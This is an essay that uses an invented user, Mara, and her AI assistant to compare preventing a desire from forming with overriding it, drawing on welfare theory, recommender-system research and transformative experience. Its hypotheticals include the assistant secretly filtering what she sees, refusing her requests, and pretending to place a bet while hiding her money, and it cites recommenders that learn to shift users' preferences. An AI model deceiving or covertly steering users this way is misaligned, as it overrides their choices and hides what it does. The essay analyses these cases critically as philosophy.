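# Preventing a Preference from Forming versus Overriding It Once Held

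## Four ways to act on another person's desires

Someone who does not want another person to act on a desire can keep the desire from arising or block it once it exists. For example, a government can ban casino advertisements to try to keep people from wanting to go, or it can close the casinos, which stops people from going without changing their desire to.

Philosophers have long debated parts of this comparison, mostly separately, in work on what makes a life go well, paternalism, power, and how poverty or oppression shapes what people want. The comparison now also arises with software. Recommender systems, which choose the videos or posts that each user sees, learn what people like and then influence what they do. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, argue that such systems also change what people want, as a side effect of changing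 their behaviour. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think it implausible that AI systems could avoid influencing preferences at all.

In an invented case, Mara has never placed a bet. Her AI assistant controls what she sees, including advertisements, and carries out her requests, including payments. The assistant could act on her desire to bet, or on her lack of one, in four ways.

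| Act | What the assistant does | Who holds the desire, and when | Who is in a position to object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing | Filters out whatever would interest Mara in betting | No one, at any time | No one on behalf of the missing desire; Mara could object to the filter if she knew of it |
| Overriding | Refuses when Mara asks it to place a bet | Mara, before and after the refusal | Mara, on the spot |
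| Removing | Talks Mara out of a wish to bet | Mara before the talk, no one after it | Mara, while the talk lasts; later she may see nothing to object to |
| Creating | Interests Mara in betting | No one before, Mara after | Mara beforehand, if she knew; later she may be glad of it |

When the assistant refuses a bet, Mara's protest comes from the wish that the assistant blocked. If the assistant instead tries to remove that wish, Mara can argue back during the conversation, but if it succeeds, she will judge the result when she no longer wants what she gave up. Her contentment afterwards is weak evidence that the assistant treated her well, since a good argument and a sly one could both have produced it.

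Creating a desire has the same trouble in reverse, because Mara may thank the assistant for turning her into a keen gambler. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, recounts an extreme version imagined by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Someone offers to inject a person with an addictive drug. The person will then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and will always get one. Parfit believed that few people would accept, even though the new desire would always be satisfied. Yet teachers and friends create desires all the time, and few people mind. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues against a blanket ban on recommenders that cause preferences, because users often consent to the change.

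In practice, the same behavior can involve more than one of the four acts. An assistant that fills the freed space in Mara's feed with chess prevents one interest and may create another. An assistant that refuses twenty bets in a row overrides the wish to bet and may eventually remove it.

### Desires, preferences and desires about desires

Whether Mara holds a desire at a given moment depends on what a desire is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes a state of mind that tends to affect action, feeling and thought. A person who wants tea will typically make some, dislike going without it, and keep thinking about it. On the most widely held theory, only the link to action is essential, and to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. The disposition can be inactive for long stretches. Someone may want new skates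 for two or three months but think of them only now and then. Philosophers call a desire "occurrent" while it is active in a person's mind and "standing" while it is not.

This affects what counts as preventing a desire. Suppose Mara picked up a wish to bet last summer and has not thought of it since. She already has the desire, so a filter that keeps betting out of her sight does not prevent it. The filter keeps the desire inactive and so, probably, unfulfilled, which is closer to overriding it. Some philosophers, however, hold that standing desires are only dispositions to generate desires, not real desires. On their view, the same filter does prevent a desire. The dispute does not arise in Mara's case as first described, because she has no present inclination to seek out betting, though she would take to it if she saw enough of it.

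The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a person's own evaluation of one thing relative to another, whereas a desire has a single object. Mara can want to bet and still prefer to keep her money, so a refusal would frustrate her desire but satisfy her preference. Preventing a desire from forming tends to leave a gap in her ranking. If she has never thought about betting, she may rank an evening at the races neither above nor below an evening at the cinema. Such gaps are common and often harmless, since someone who knows her favourite among five options has no need to rank the other four. Most of the arguments about preventing and overriding apply to desires and preferences alike.

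People also have desires about their own desires. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wanting to yell at a drunken reveller under the window is a first-order desire, and wanting not to act on that urge is a second-order desire. "Higher-order" covers the second order and anything above it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt built an account of free will on this distinction in 1971. His unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to be moved by that craving. Frankfurt thought such a person can meaningfully say that what moves him is "a force other than his own" (quoted in Pomona College course notes). He contrasted the addict with the "wanton", who may also have conflicting desires but has no preference about which of them moves him to act. Franklin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of higher-order attitude. Meta-preferences are about which preferences to have,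 and preference-change preferences are about the process by which one comes to have them.

Mara may have desires about which interests she develops, and how, before she has any interest in betting. She may have watched her father become a gambler and hope never to become one, in which case the filter serves a wish she already has. Or she may want to find her own interests without anyone steering her. The filter then frustrates that desire while preventing a new one, so Mara does have a complaint, if she ever finds out. Higher-order desires also complicate refusals. If Mara asks to bet but wishes she didn't want to, an assistant that refuses opposes one of her desires and serves another.

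### Frustration without the feeling

Overriding a desire frustrates it, though philosophers use "frustrate" in a sense that doesn't require the person to feel frustrated. On the standard view, as Heathwood sets it out, a desire is fulfilled if the thing the person wants happens, whether or not the person feels fulfilled or even knows. In another of Parfit's cases, someone meets a stranger who has what looks like a fatal disease and strongly wants the stranger to recover. The stranger does recover, but the two never meet again, and the person never learns that the desire was fulfilled. A desire can also be frustrated without the person knowing. If someone is strongly averse to their spouse having an affair and the spouse has one in secret, that desire is frustrated, even though the person may feel perfectly content.

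Theories of welfare disagree about whether unfelt frustration harms anyone, but the distinction is useful even before that dispute is settled. Suppose the assistant tells Mara it has placed her bet, later reports that the horse lost, and quietly leaves a matching sum in a savings account she never checks. The assistant has overridden her desire to bet, and it has hidden this from her as well as any filter could. Comparing an open refusal with a secret filter therefore changes both the kind of interference and whether it is hidden, and the filter may seem wrong because it is secret.

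### What would have happened otherwise

Nothing about Mara today shows that the assistant prevented anything. She does not want to bet, but neither do plenty of people who have no filter. Saying that the filter prevented a desire means comparing what happened with a baseline in which the assistant did not filter and Mara came to want to bet. Overriding does not need that baseline in the same way, because Mara's request shows what she wants.

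*Low impact agency* (2023), a review of work on AI systems that disturb the world as little as possible, distinguishes three possible points of comparison: the world as it was when the system started, the world as it would be if the system had never acted, and the world as it would be if the system did not act from now on. In Mara's case, whether the filter did anything depends on which one we choose. She had no wish to bet when the filter started and has none ten years later, so measured against the starting point, the filter has changed nothing about her wish to bet. An advertisement that slipped through and caught her interest would count as a change.

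*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) reports a small version of this result. In a simulated sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, and an agent can reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. When the researchers penalised the agent for irreversible departures from the starting state, it took the dish away, because an eaten dish cannot be restored. The customer is already hungry, so the agent overrides a desire rather than preventing one, and a simulated restaurant is very different from a person's reading and viewing. But the point about the baseline still applies, because anyone who equates "no change from the start" with "no interference" will count successfully preventing a desire as no interference.

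Comparing the filter with inaction avoids this, but it is unclear what inaction would be for a system that selects everything Mara sees. It might be an unsorted stream, or whatever her previous software would have shown her. If betting companies have paid for much of the unsorted stream, that baseline already contains other people's attempts to create the desire, and the filter largely cancels them. Kanwal and Tran accept that the appropriate baseline depends on context. It may be minimal intervention in some settings, or what a human tutor would have done in education. They add that a no-intervention baseline is not enough where a person's preferences are already on a harmful course, as in addiction.

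Even if people agreed on a baseline, it would be hard to observe. A user's history can help predict what they will come to prefer, but, as *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) explains, it cannot readily show what they would have preferred if a different system had served them from the first day. All of Mara's history was recorded with the filter on. A trial comparing many users with and without filters might show that, on average, filters reduce the desire to bet, but it could not show that Mara would have acquired that desire without one.

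### Effects that nobody intended

Preventing, as defined here, can be unintentional. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the difference between intended effects and side effects with an omelette and a vase. An agent cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs, so breaking them is part of the task. An agent that breaks a vase while crossing a room could have gone round it, so the breakage is a side effect.

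Mara's assistant might filter out betting offers to keep her from gambling. It might instead block all messages from unknown companies to protect her from fraud, which would also block the betting offers. Mara ends up without the desire in both cases. But if a friend tells her about the races, an assistant that aims to keep her from gambling has a reason to try something else, perhaps to talk her out of it, while one that aims to stop fraud has no reason to act. An intended effect therefore tends to be more persistent, and it is also easier to blame someone for it.

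Some effects fall between intended and accidental because someone notices them and lets them continue. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) describes an online shop whose recommender learns to shift customers' preferences to raise sales, to the customers' detriment, although nobody designed it to. If the owners know what the system is doing and choose not to correct it, the original lack of intent does little to excuse them.

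It is harder to override a desire without realizing it, at least when overriding means refusing a request, because the person refusing knows what was asked. A filter can prevent desires from forming for years without anyone knowing, including the people who run it.

### Two opposing intuitions

The objection to overriding is that it goes against what Mara wants now. She has asked to place a bet with her own money, and the assistant substitutes its judgement for hers on a matter she has just decided. The filter never does this, because it keeps her from wanting to bet in the first place. She is never refused, so there is no disappointment to explain to her. If somebody is going to keep her away from betting, the filter looks like the gentler method, since it spares her both the temptation and the argument.

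Critics of preventing agree that Mara is not disappointed, but point out that this is because she does not know about the filter. If the assistant openly refused, she could ask for reasons, switch to another assistant or walk to a betting shop. With the filter, she has no refusal to dispute, and even if she suspected it, she could hardly prove that she would otherwise have wanted to bet.

Political theorists know this worry from Steven Lukes's *Power: A Radical View* (1974). Earlier writers had looked for power in open conflicts, where one side gets its way, and their critics had pointed to the power to keep an issue off the agenda. Lukes went further, arguing that "the most effective and insidious use of power" is to keep such conflict from arising (quoted in Daniel Little's blog post *Lukes on power*, 2010). But Lukes defined power over someone as affecting them in a manner contrary to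 their interests, so his argument applies to Mara only if the filter is contrary to hers. A filter that spares her a ruinous habit may well be in her interests.

An objector who grants this can still complain that Mara never got to weigh the desire. A person who wants to bet can look up the odds, try it with ten euros, and decide whether it is dull or worth the money. Mara never considered whether to bet, so she has not decided against it.

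Defenders of prevention can answer that no one can consider every desire they might have had. Mara has never considered whether she wants to breed falcons, and nobody has wronged her. Anything that selects what she sees will leave most possible desires unformed. This seems a good answer if the complaint is only that she missed a chance to consider a desire. It is weaker against a filter that targets one desire and hides this from her, since nobody is keeping falcons from Mara. But a filter need not be secret, and she may have asked for it, just as she may have told the assistant last year to refuse any bet she requests. Even if she knows about the filter and agreed to it, people can still disagree about whether she has lost anything by never wanting to bet, given that she is missing nothing she wants.

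## Whether a desire that never forms is a loss

Suppose Mara would have enjoyed betting small sums, losing a little money and looking forward to Saturdays. Because of the filter, she never wants to bet. She goes without something she would have liked, but she doesn't miss it. Whether that is a loss depends on what makes a life go well.

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, divided theories of well-being into three kinds. Hedonists think the best life is the happiest one. Objective list theorists think certain things, such as knowledge or being a good parent, are good for people whether or not they want them. On both views, a missing desire matters only for what would have come with it, so Mara has lost whatever pleasure or achievement betting would have brought her. The third kind ties well-being to desires themselves, which makes it harder to say whether a missing desire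 is a loss.

*Hidden Desires* (Yu 2022) sets out the standard version of desire-satisfaction theory, on which satisfied desires make a person better off, frustrated desires make her worse off, and stronger desires count for more. A simple model adds up the strengths of the satisfied desires and subtracts the strengths of the frustrated ones. We can raise that total in two ways. In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke gives the example of Ann, who has a banana and wants an apple. We could give her an apple or make her prefer the banana. If only the total matters, it makes no difference which we do.

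Zinke imagines a machine that deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and installs very strong preferences for whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, the machine makes its users long for an even number. Their preferences are perfectly satisfied, yet many people would not want to be plugged in. Zinke still allows that changing preferences may sometimes be right. If a teenager dreams of being a pop star but cannot sing, her parents may do well to interest her in painting or punk. Perhaps we should satisfy the preferences people have and change them only when that is impossible. But Zinke doubts that preference satisfaction alone can justify this rule, because the rule seems to rest on the value of people's autonomy.

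### Rawls's objection and Barry's reply

The political philosopher John Rawls raised a similar objection in 1982. If overall satisfaction is all that matters, people must be ready "to abandon attachments and loyalties" whenever they expect more satisfaction from new ones. They would, for example, leave a happy marriage for a slightly more satisfying hobby. Rawls called people who live like this "bare persons".

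Barry (1989), in *Utilitarianism and Preference Change*, replied that Rawls had attacked only one version of the theory. Someone can think it good for people to get what they actually want without thinking that they should have as many satisfied wants as possible. Barry's slogan was that we favour "making desires satisfied" but are neutral about "making satisfied desires". In a film he mentions, a failed songwriter makes a pact with the Devil to become a success. The Devil puts him into the body and career of an established rock star, while someone else takes over his old life, including his house and wife. The songwriter complains that this was not the bargain, and Barry agrees. He had wanted his own songs to be hits and everything else to stay the same.

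Barry distinguishes two views of what benefits a person. On the proactive view, Mara benefits if she gains a new desire and then satisfies it. On the reactive view, she benefits only from satisfying desires she already has, in some sense. Fehige's *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998) defends a third position, antifrustrationism, which holds that a frustrated desire is bad but a satisfied desire is no better than having no desire.

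### The three views in numbers

Suppose Mara wants to cycle to the coast this summer, with a strength of 5. She could also come to want to bet, with a strength of 12. She can afford both, and neither affects anything else she cares about. The assistant can leave her alone, filter out betting so that she never comes to want it, or spend the trip money on turning her into a contented gambler who still wants the trip she can no longer take.

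| What happens | Proactive | Reactive | Antifrustrationist |
|---|---|---|---|
| She takes the trip and never wants to bet | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| She takes the trip, comes to want to bet, and bets | 5 + 12 = 17 | 5 | 0 |
| She takes the trip, comes to want to bet, and cannot | 5 − 12 = −7 | 5, or −7 if new frustrations count | −12 |
| She loses the trip, comes to want to bet, and bets | 12 − 5 = 7 | −5 | −5 |

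The reactive scores are based on what Mara wants when the assistant chooses. Of the two things, she wants only the trip at that point.

If the filter prevents Mara's wish to bet, she gets the scores for taking the trip and never wanting to bet. Whether that helps or harms her depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the wish would not have formed anyway, the filter changes none of her scores. If she would have wanted to bet and done so, the filter lowers her proactive score from 17 to 5 and leaves the other two unchanged. If she would have wanted to bet and been unable to, the filter raises her score by 12 on both the proactive and the antifrustrationist views. People who hold the reactive view have to decide what to say about this last case. Giving someone a desire that she cannot satisfy seems harmful, but if new frustrations count against her, it is natural to ask why new satisfactions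 do not count for her.

On the proactive view, the replacement is worth 7 and leaving Mara alone is worth 5, so it is better to replace her desire for the trip with a desire to bet, even though she objects. The replacement is better only if the new desire is more than twice as strong as the old one, because overriding the old desire turns a gain of 5 into a loss of 5. The replacement takes her from 5 to −5 on the reactive view, and from 0 to −5 on the antifrustrationist view.

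Those two views agree here, but they differ if the assistant removes Mara's wish for the trip instead of frustrating it. The replacement then scores 0 under antifrustrationism, the same as leaving her alone, because no frustrated desire is left. A defender of the reactive view can still object that Mara wanted the trip when the assistant acted and did not get it. On the proactive view, removing the wish makes the replacement even more attractive, with a score of 12.

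The proactive view does better where nothing has to be given up. If someone introduces a friend to a dish or a hobby that the friend comes to love, the friend seems to have gained something. A person who cares about very little also seems to be missing something, even if she gets the few things she wants. The proactive view also offers an explanation of why death is bad for people who have no strong desires about their future, such as newborns and carefree teenagers. They lose all the desires they would have gone on to form and satisfy. On the reactive view, the loss must lie in desires they already have, and they may not have many.

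But the proactive view also implies that people suffer such losses constantly. Mara might have loved falconry, and on this view she is worse off for never having taken it up, unless it would have crowded out something she wanted more. This sounds less strange if it means only that her life could have been better, not that someone wronged her.

### The drug and the tree

Parfit's addictive drug is meant to show that some satisfied desires do a person no good. In his example, an addict wakes each morning with a strong desire for an injection. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful in itself, but the desire becomes very painful if it isn't satisfied within an hour. The rest of her life goes on as before. She would rather not be addicted and later regrets it, but these feelings may be much weaker than her morning desires. Theories that add up all of a person's desires, which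 Parfit called "Summative", therefore imply that the drug makes her life go better, and he found this implausible.

Parfit favoured "Global" theories, which count only preferences about a whole life, or about some part of it considered as a whole. The addict's preference not to be addicted is global. Her separate morning desires are not counted, because she has already taken them into account in forming that preference. The more obvious repair, ignoring any desire that the person would prefer not to have, would imply that agony is not bad for the person suffering it. She would prefer not to have her intense desire for the pain to stop, since without that desire it would not be pain, and so the desire would be ignored.

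Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, finds the definition unclear, because an addict can also consider this morning's injection as a whole, and then her desire for it would seem to count. He also doubts that the case is possible as described. The addict wants the injection very much, knows she is getting it, and still wants it while it happens. On Parfit's own account, a pleasure is an experience that someone wants while having it, so the injections should be pleasant. If they are also harmless, it is hard to see how the drug differs from coffee, which she might crave and drink each morning after a friend introduces her to it. She does wish she were not addicted, but Heathwood compares this wish to the aversion to innocent pleasures that a strict religious upbringing can leave. It would be best to lose the aversion, but someone who can't may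 still be better off with the pleasures.

Fehige has an example that doesn't involve craving. We give Kate a pill that makes her want the tree closest to Sydney Opera House to be red, and then we paint it red. Fehige asks, "have we really done her a favour?" Kate need not feel any pleasure, since she may never learn what colour the tree is. But the example has its own weakness, which is that the tree has nothing to do with Kate's life. Some desire theorists count only desires about one's own life, as Parfit did when he set out what he called the Success Theory. They can deny that the red tree benefits Kate while still accepting that satisfying a new desire can benefit someone.

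Peter Singer has compared antifrustrationism to a ledger in which acquiring a desire creates a debit and satisfying the desire cancels it. If Mara comes to want to bet, she owes 12, and betting brings her back to zero. This explains why acquiring the desire does her no good, even though satisfying it once she has it does.

On Fehige's view, however, satisfying a desire adds nothing to the value of a life. A life in which every desire is satisfied is therefore no better than never having been born, and a life with a single frustrated desire is worse. Fehige and the philosopher David Benatar both accept this, but it is a lot to accept in order to avoid saying that Kate benefited when a pill gave her a desire and a pot of paint was used to satisfy it.

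### Hidden desires

Yu defends the standard theory by arguing that such examples leave out desires that real people would have. The main case, from Dorsey's *Preferences and Prudential Reasons* (2019), is about Faith, an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to become an astronaut. She can take the last tests, which she would pass, or take a pill that makes her want to remain a pilot. In Yu's version, the pill removes the old desire entirely and replaces it with an equally strong one. The theory then seems to imply that, as far as her own interests go, Faith should be indifferent, but most people think she should take the tests.

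But Faith probably wants other things. Yu suggests three: to keep the desires that make her who she is, not to have her mind changed by artificial means, and to live a meaningful life. These can be standing desires that she is not thinking about. Suppose that her desire to be an astronaut has a strength of 5 and that she has one such standing desire, to keep that ambition, with a strength of 3. If she becomes an astronaut, she scores 5 + 3 = 8. If she takes the pill, she scores 5 for remaining a pilot but loses 3 because her desire to keep the ambition is frustrated, for a total of 2.

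An objector can redesign the pill so that it also gives Faith a desire to lose her old ambition, also with a strength of 3. The pill then scores 5 − 3 + 3 = 5, still short of 8. If the added desire has a strength of 6, both options score 8, and Yu accepts that Faith should then be indifferent as far as her own interests go. She might still have other reasons to become an astronaut, such as self-respect.

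The same move works in Mara's case. Suppose she also wants nobody to steer her interests, and this desire has a strength of 3. If the assistant leaves her alone, she scores 5 + 3 = 8. If it replaces the trip with betting, she scores 12 − 5 − 3 = 4. Replacement is then no longer better for her under the standard theory, and it would be better only if the new desire had a strength of more than 16.

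This explains well why people recoil from pills, since most people do have desires like these, but it makes the protection depend on having them. Yu accepts this and gives the example of a small child who wants chocolate ice cream but could just as easily come to want vanilla and get vanilla. If she has no other desires about the matter, her welfare is the same either way. That seems right for ice cream, but it is less comfortable for a person who has never thought about whether others should shape her desires, because she may have very little protection.

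### Arneson's pill

In 2006 the philosopher Richard Arneson imagined being offered a pill that would change what he cares about. He is married to Sam, close to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. The pill would replace all this with a taste for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television, and would leave him more satisfied over his lifetime. In *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, St. Jules (2024) changes the example to make the new life harder to look down on. After taking the pill, Arneson would want only to learn about the world, and would live modestly and happily, reading about science. St. Jules also stipulates that the gains outweigh all the losses, including any frustrated global or hidden desires, so neither Parfit's solution nor Yu's applies.

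St. Jules holds that if Arneson would rather keep his attachments, the pill would be worse for him, however satisfied it would make him. One reply is that people often misjudge what is good for them, for instance by giving too little weight to how they will feel later. But someone who neglects his pension is neglecting feelings he will have, whereas the contented science reader's feelings will exist only if Arneson takes the pill. If he refuses, he neglects no desire that he has or ever will have.

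Another reply is that taking the pill would be better for Arneson but forcing it on him would be wrong. St. Jules finds it odd for a rule to protect people from what is best for them. This objection is less convincing, because many people think it wrong to force something on an unwilling adult even when they agree it would be good for that person. Arneson's own reaction also counts against St. Jules's view, since he thought that if a friend swallowed such a pill by accident, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake.

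St. Jules proposes "preference-affecting" views, which apply Barry's slogan to preferences and other attitudes. They are modelled on Jan Narveson's 1973 claim that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. If that is right, creating a happier person would not make up for killing someone. Likewise, on preference-affecting views, a new desire cannot make up for frustrating or removing an old one. Presentist versions count only desires that exist now, while necessitarian versions count those that would exist whatever we chose. St. Jules thinks the question may become practical if people can one day reprogram conscious artificial minds.

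Goodin (1991), in *Actual Preferences, Actual People*, also draws the parallel between instilling a preference and giving birth to a person. Goodin objects to maximising satisfied wants for its own sake because this treats wants as if they existed apart from people and had moral claims of their own. In Goodin's view, what matters is how the lives of the people who have those wants go.

That is a reason not to treat desires as though they were people, and it also weakens the analogy somewhat. If a couple decide not to have a child, nobody goes without a happy life. But if Mara never comes to want to bet, she still exists, and we can compare her life with the one she would have had. So someone can think that creating happy people is neutral because nobody misses out if they are never created, and still think that people can miss out on desires.

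### Why the reactive view is hard to state

The reactive view is difficult to turn into a theory of well-being. Suppose a stage hypnotist makes Mara want an accordion. On the reactive view, the hypnotist has done her no favour, even if an accordion is already on its way. But once she wants one, getting it surely benefits her (Post-Acquisition Benefit). Now suppose her brother learns of the plan, cannot stop it, and orders an accordion to arrive the day after the show. He benefits her too, even though she does not want an accordion when he pays for it (Bystander Benefit). If both principles are true, satisfying the implanted desire makes Mara's life go better, and it is hard to see how giving her the desire and then satisfying it could fail to do so.

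Antifrustrationism is consistent with both principles, since the hypnotist makes Mara worse off by giving her an unmet desire, and the accordion makes up for that by satisfying it. But people drawn to the reactive view usually start from the thought that others should not rearrange their desires and call it a benefit. That thought gives no reason to believe that a perfectly satisfied life is worth no more than no life. Ignoring desires because of how they arose doesn't help either, since the accordion would then do Mara no good even after she wants it.

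Actualism is the theory that how good any possible course of events is for a person depends on the desires she actually has. If the hypnotist leaves Mara alone, she has no desire for an accordion, so wanting and getting one would not have been better for her. If he hypnotises her and she gets her accordion, actualism implies that the hypnosis itself did not benefit her, because by the desires she now has, an accordion would have been just as good for her without it. This reason is odd, since without the hypnosis she would have had no use for an accordion.

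Heathwood takes another problem for actualism from Parfit. Someone stays at home to read *King Lear* and is glad she did, but if she had gone to a party instead, she would have been glad of that. Whichever she does, actualism implies it was the better choice. Heathwood's own example is a billionaire who offers people a "Brand-New Life" in another city, with friends and a career that don't appeal to them now, plus a pill that will make them want all of it. Actualism implies this life is worse for those who turn it down and better for those who accept. Heathwood thinks it would be better for both groups, because it would satisfy more of the desires they would then have. He also says he would turn it down, and that doing so does not seem irrational.

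We could instead ignore desires that a person does not have yet. Before the show, it would then be true that hypnotising Mara does her no good, and after the show it would be true that the accordion does. But this also makes saving for retirement pointless for a twenty-five-year-old who doesn't care about retirement now but knows she will. It implies that Mara's brother does nothing for her when he orders the accordion early. And how well Mara's whole life went would depend on when somebody asked.

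Unlike Mara's brother, the hypnotist decides whether she will want an accordion. Choice-relative desire satisfactionism builds on this difference by counting a desire, from a particular person's perspective at a particular time, only if its existence does not depend on what that person does then. Before the show, Mara's desire counts from her brother's perspective but not from the hypnotist's, so the hypnotist cannot benefit her by creating it. After the show, it counts from the hypnotist's perspective too, so he can benefit her by buying the accordion.

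This captures both principles, but it has serious drawbacks. Mara's well-being now has a level only relative to a particular person at a particular time, so two people could agree on every fact of her life, disagree about how well it went, and both be right. Her brother has to regard the hypnosis as good for her, because the new desire counts from his perspective. The hypnotist has to regard it the same way once the session is over. And if Mara has no control over whether the hypnosis happens, she has to regard it as a benefit too, even while the hypnotist correctly denies that it is one. These are strange results for a view that was supposed to respect Mara's own perspective on her life.

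### Moving the view to reasons for action

Dorsey suggests a different way to give existing desires priority. He distinguishes a person's "welfare score", which is how well off she is, from what she has reason to do for her own sake. On his account, she has such a reason only to pursue things that are good for her independently of what she is about to do. Becoming an astronaut is good for Faith now because she wants it. Remaining a pilot would become good for her only if she took the pill, so that benefit cannot be a reason to take the pill.

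Dorsey does not need to make welfare relative to an observer, because reasons already belong to a particular person at a particular time. His account also extends to other people. The assistant would have no reason, for Mara's sake, to give her a wish to bet, but would have a reason to satisfy that wish once she had it.

The drawback is that something can be in a person's self-interest and still leave them worse off. Dorsey accepts this and defends it with a variation on Arneson's pill. An athlete can pursue his Olympic ambitions with mixed success, or take a pill that makes him want only to be competent at shuffleboard, which he easily would be. Dorsey thinks settling for shuffleboard would be "a terrible tragedy" even if it gave the athlete a higher welfare score. But people who share that reaction may well think the athlete would be worse off after taking the pill. If so, the example casts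 doubt on the welfare score and does not show that self-interest can conflict with it.

Yu objects that people sometimes have reason to change what they want. Someone who prefers Japanese food may have good reason to try Burmese food for the first time if she would come to love it much more. A man who badly wants to be taller but can't be has reason to become content with his height.

Heathwood is somewhat drawn to Dorsey's verdict about Faith, but argues in *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change Your Desires…?* (2024) that the example is skewed in its favour, because people dislike mind-altering pills, Faith's ambition is an old one, and being an astronaut sounds like the greater achievement. So he describes a man, Riesen, who has to paint his house white or grey. Riesen prefers white, but if he thought about it for longer he would come to prefer grey, and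 he will be happy with whichever he picks. Dorsey's account seems to imply that Riesen should choose white now, but Heathwood thinks it makes no difference.

His other case is harder to answer. Steven is severely depressed and does not care what weather he lives in, now or later. Two drugs would cure him equally well, but one would make him prefer cold weather and the other warm weather. He will live in Fargo, North Dakota, whatever happens. He should obviously take the drug that will make him like the cold. But he will have that preference only if he takes the drug, so on Dorsey's account the preference cannot be a reason for taking it.

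Barry's neutrality is least convincing in the case of Steven, who, unlike Arneson and Mara, has no present desire that the choice would frustrate. One response is to give some weight to satisfying new desires while giving existing ones priority. St. Jules considers a view of this kind, on which replacing someone's attachments could be better for them only if the gain were large enough, and rejects it as still imposing too much from outside. The view does at least give the right answer about Steven. Another response is to accept the proactive view of well-being and treat autonomy as a separate reason against interfering, though a large enough gain in well-being could outweigh that reason.

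### What the views imply about preventing and overriding

Considered by itself, Mara's wish to bet has a strength of 12. Suppose she could have satisfied it. On the proactive view, preventing the wish leaves her 12 worse off, and overriding it once she has it leaves her 24 worse off, because she goes from 12 to −12. On the antifrustrationist view, preventing it leaves her no worse off, and overriding it leaves her 12 worse off. On the reactive view, preventing it also leaves her no worse off, but overriding it once she has it leaves her 24 worse off. Overriding the wish is therefore worse than preventing it on all three views, but preventing it is a loss to Mara only on the proactive view.

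Now suppose that the assistant will refuse to place bets in any case. The filter then spares Mara a frustrated desire, which is an improvement of 12 on both the proactive and the antifrustrationist views. The filter is also better on the reactive view if new frustrations count as harms. If the reactive view is instead neutral about new desires of every kind, the assistant has no reason to filter beforehand, even though it can foresee that it will refuse and that refusing will harm her once she wants to bet.

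These scores leave out other desires of Mara's that betting might affect, such as keeping her savings, and what she wants for her own development. Suppose she has a desire with a strength of 3 that nobody steer her interests. A secret filter frustrates this desire, while an open refusal satisfies it. On the proactive view, the filter then scores −3 and the refusal 3 − 12 = −9, so the filter is still better for her. The filter becomes worse if the desire is stronger than 6, or stronger than 12 on the antifrustrationist view, which gives no credit for satisfying it. Some people will think a secret filter is worse even if Mara would hardly mind it, but they can't object that it leaves more of her desires frustrated.

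## Experiences that change what a person wants

Every score for Mara so far depends on knowing how strongly she will want things later, and often nobody knows that. Suppose a school in Mongolia offers her a permanent job. She has lived in one town all her life and likes it there. She can read about Mongolia and talk to people who have moved there, but she doesn't know what it would be like for her, and she suspects that after a few years she would care about different things. If the assistant stops her from going, it is hard to say whether it has kept her from making a mistake or from living a life she would have loved.

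Philosophers call such an experience transformative, a term they take from L. A. Paul's 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches people something they could not have learned without having it. Eating durian is a small example, because, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out, someone can hear that the fruit smells like dead rats and still not know what it tastes like or whether they will love it. An experience is personally transformative if it changes someone's core preferences, values or goals, which eating durian is unlikely to do. Becoming a parent is often transformative in both ways, and moving to Mongolia might be too. Paul reserves "transformative experience" for experiences that are transformative in both ways.

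### Why the usual calculation breaks down

The standard way to choose under uncertainty is to compare expected values. Villiger (2024) sets out the steps in *Transformative Experience*, an overview of the debate about Paul's book. For each option, Mara works out how much she would value each possible outcome, estimates how likely that outcome is, multiplies the two, and adds up the results. She then picks the option with the highest total.

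Paul thinks Mara can't take the first step. The value of living in Mongolia depends partly on what it would be like for her. She would normally judge that by imagining it, but she can't imagine a kind of experience she has never had. The unknown part could also be good or bad enough to outweigh everything she does know, such as the salary. In *Reply to Symposiasts*, Paul (2019) describes "a hole where we'd normally plug in the value".

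Personal change raises a separate problem. Suppose a perfectly reliable witness told Mara how much she would value her life in Mongolia once it had changed her. She would still have to decide whether to judge by her current values or the ones she would acquire, and more information about either set would not settle that.

Critics have mostly attacked Paul's claim about ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience, though nobody can say what it is like. Looking inside still seems rational. Other critics think people can imagine more than Paul allows, since someone who has helped raise a much younger sibling knows something about being a parent. Villiger reports a 2022 meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, which found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes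 no worse than about familiar ones.

Paul replies that a choice based on other people's reports is not fully one's own, and that if Mara's past experience is similar enough for her to imagine Mongolia, Mongolia would not be transformative for her. The second reply preserves the definition, but fewer experiences then meet it. Mara's ignorance seems to be a matter of degree, and a friend who knows dozens of emigrants may even be less ignorant than she is. But that friend is no better able than Mara to say which values should count.

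### Choosing in order to find out

Paul's own solution is for Mara to ask whether she wants to find out what life in Mongolia would be like and who she would become. She can answer that even though she can't know whether she would like the life. It is rational for her to go if she wants to find out, even if the move turns out badly, and to stay if she would rather not. Paul calls this choosing for "revelation".

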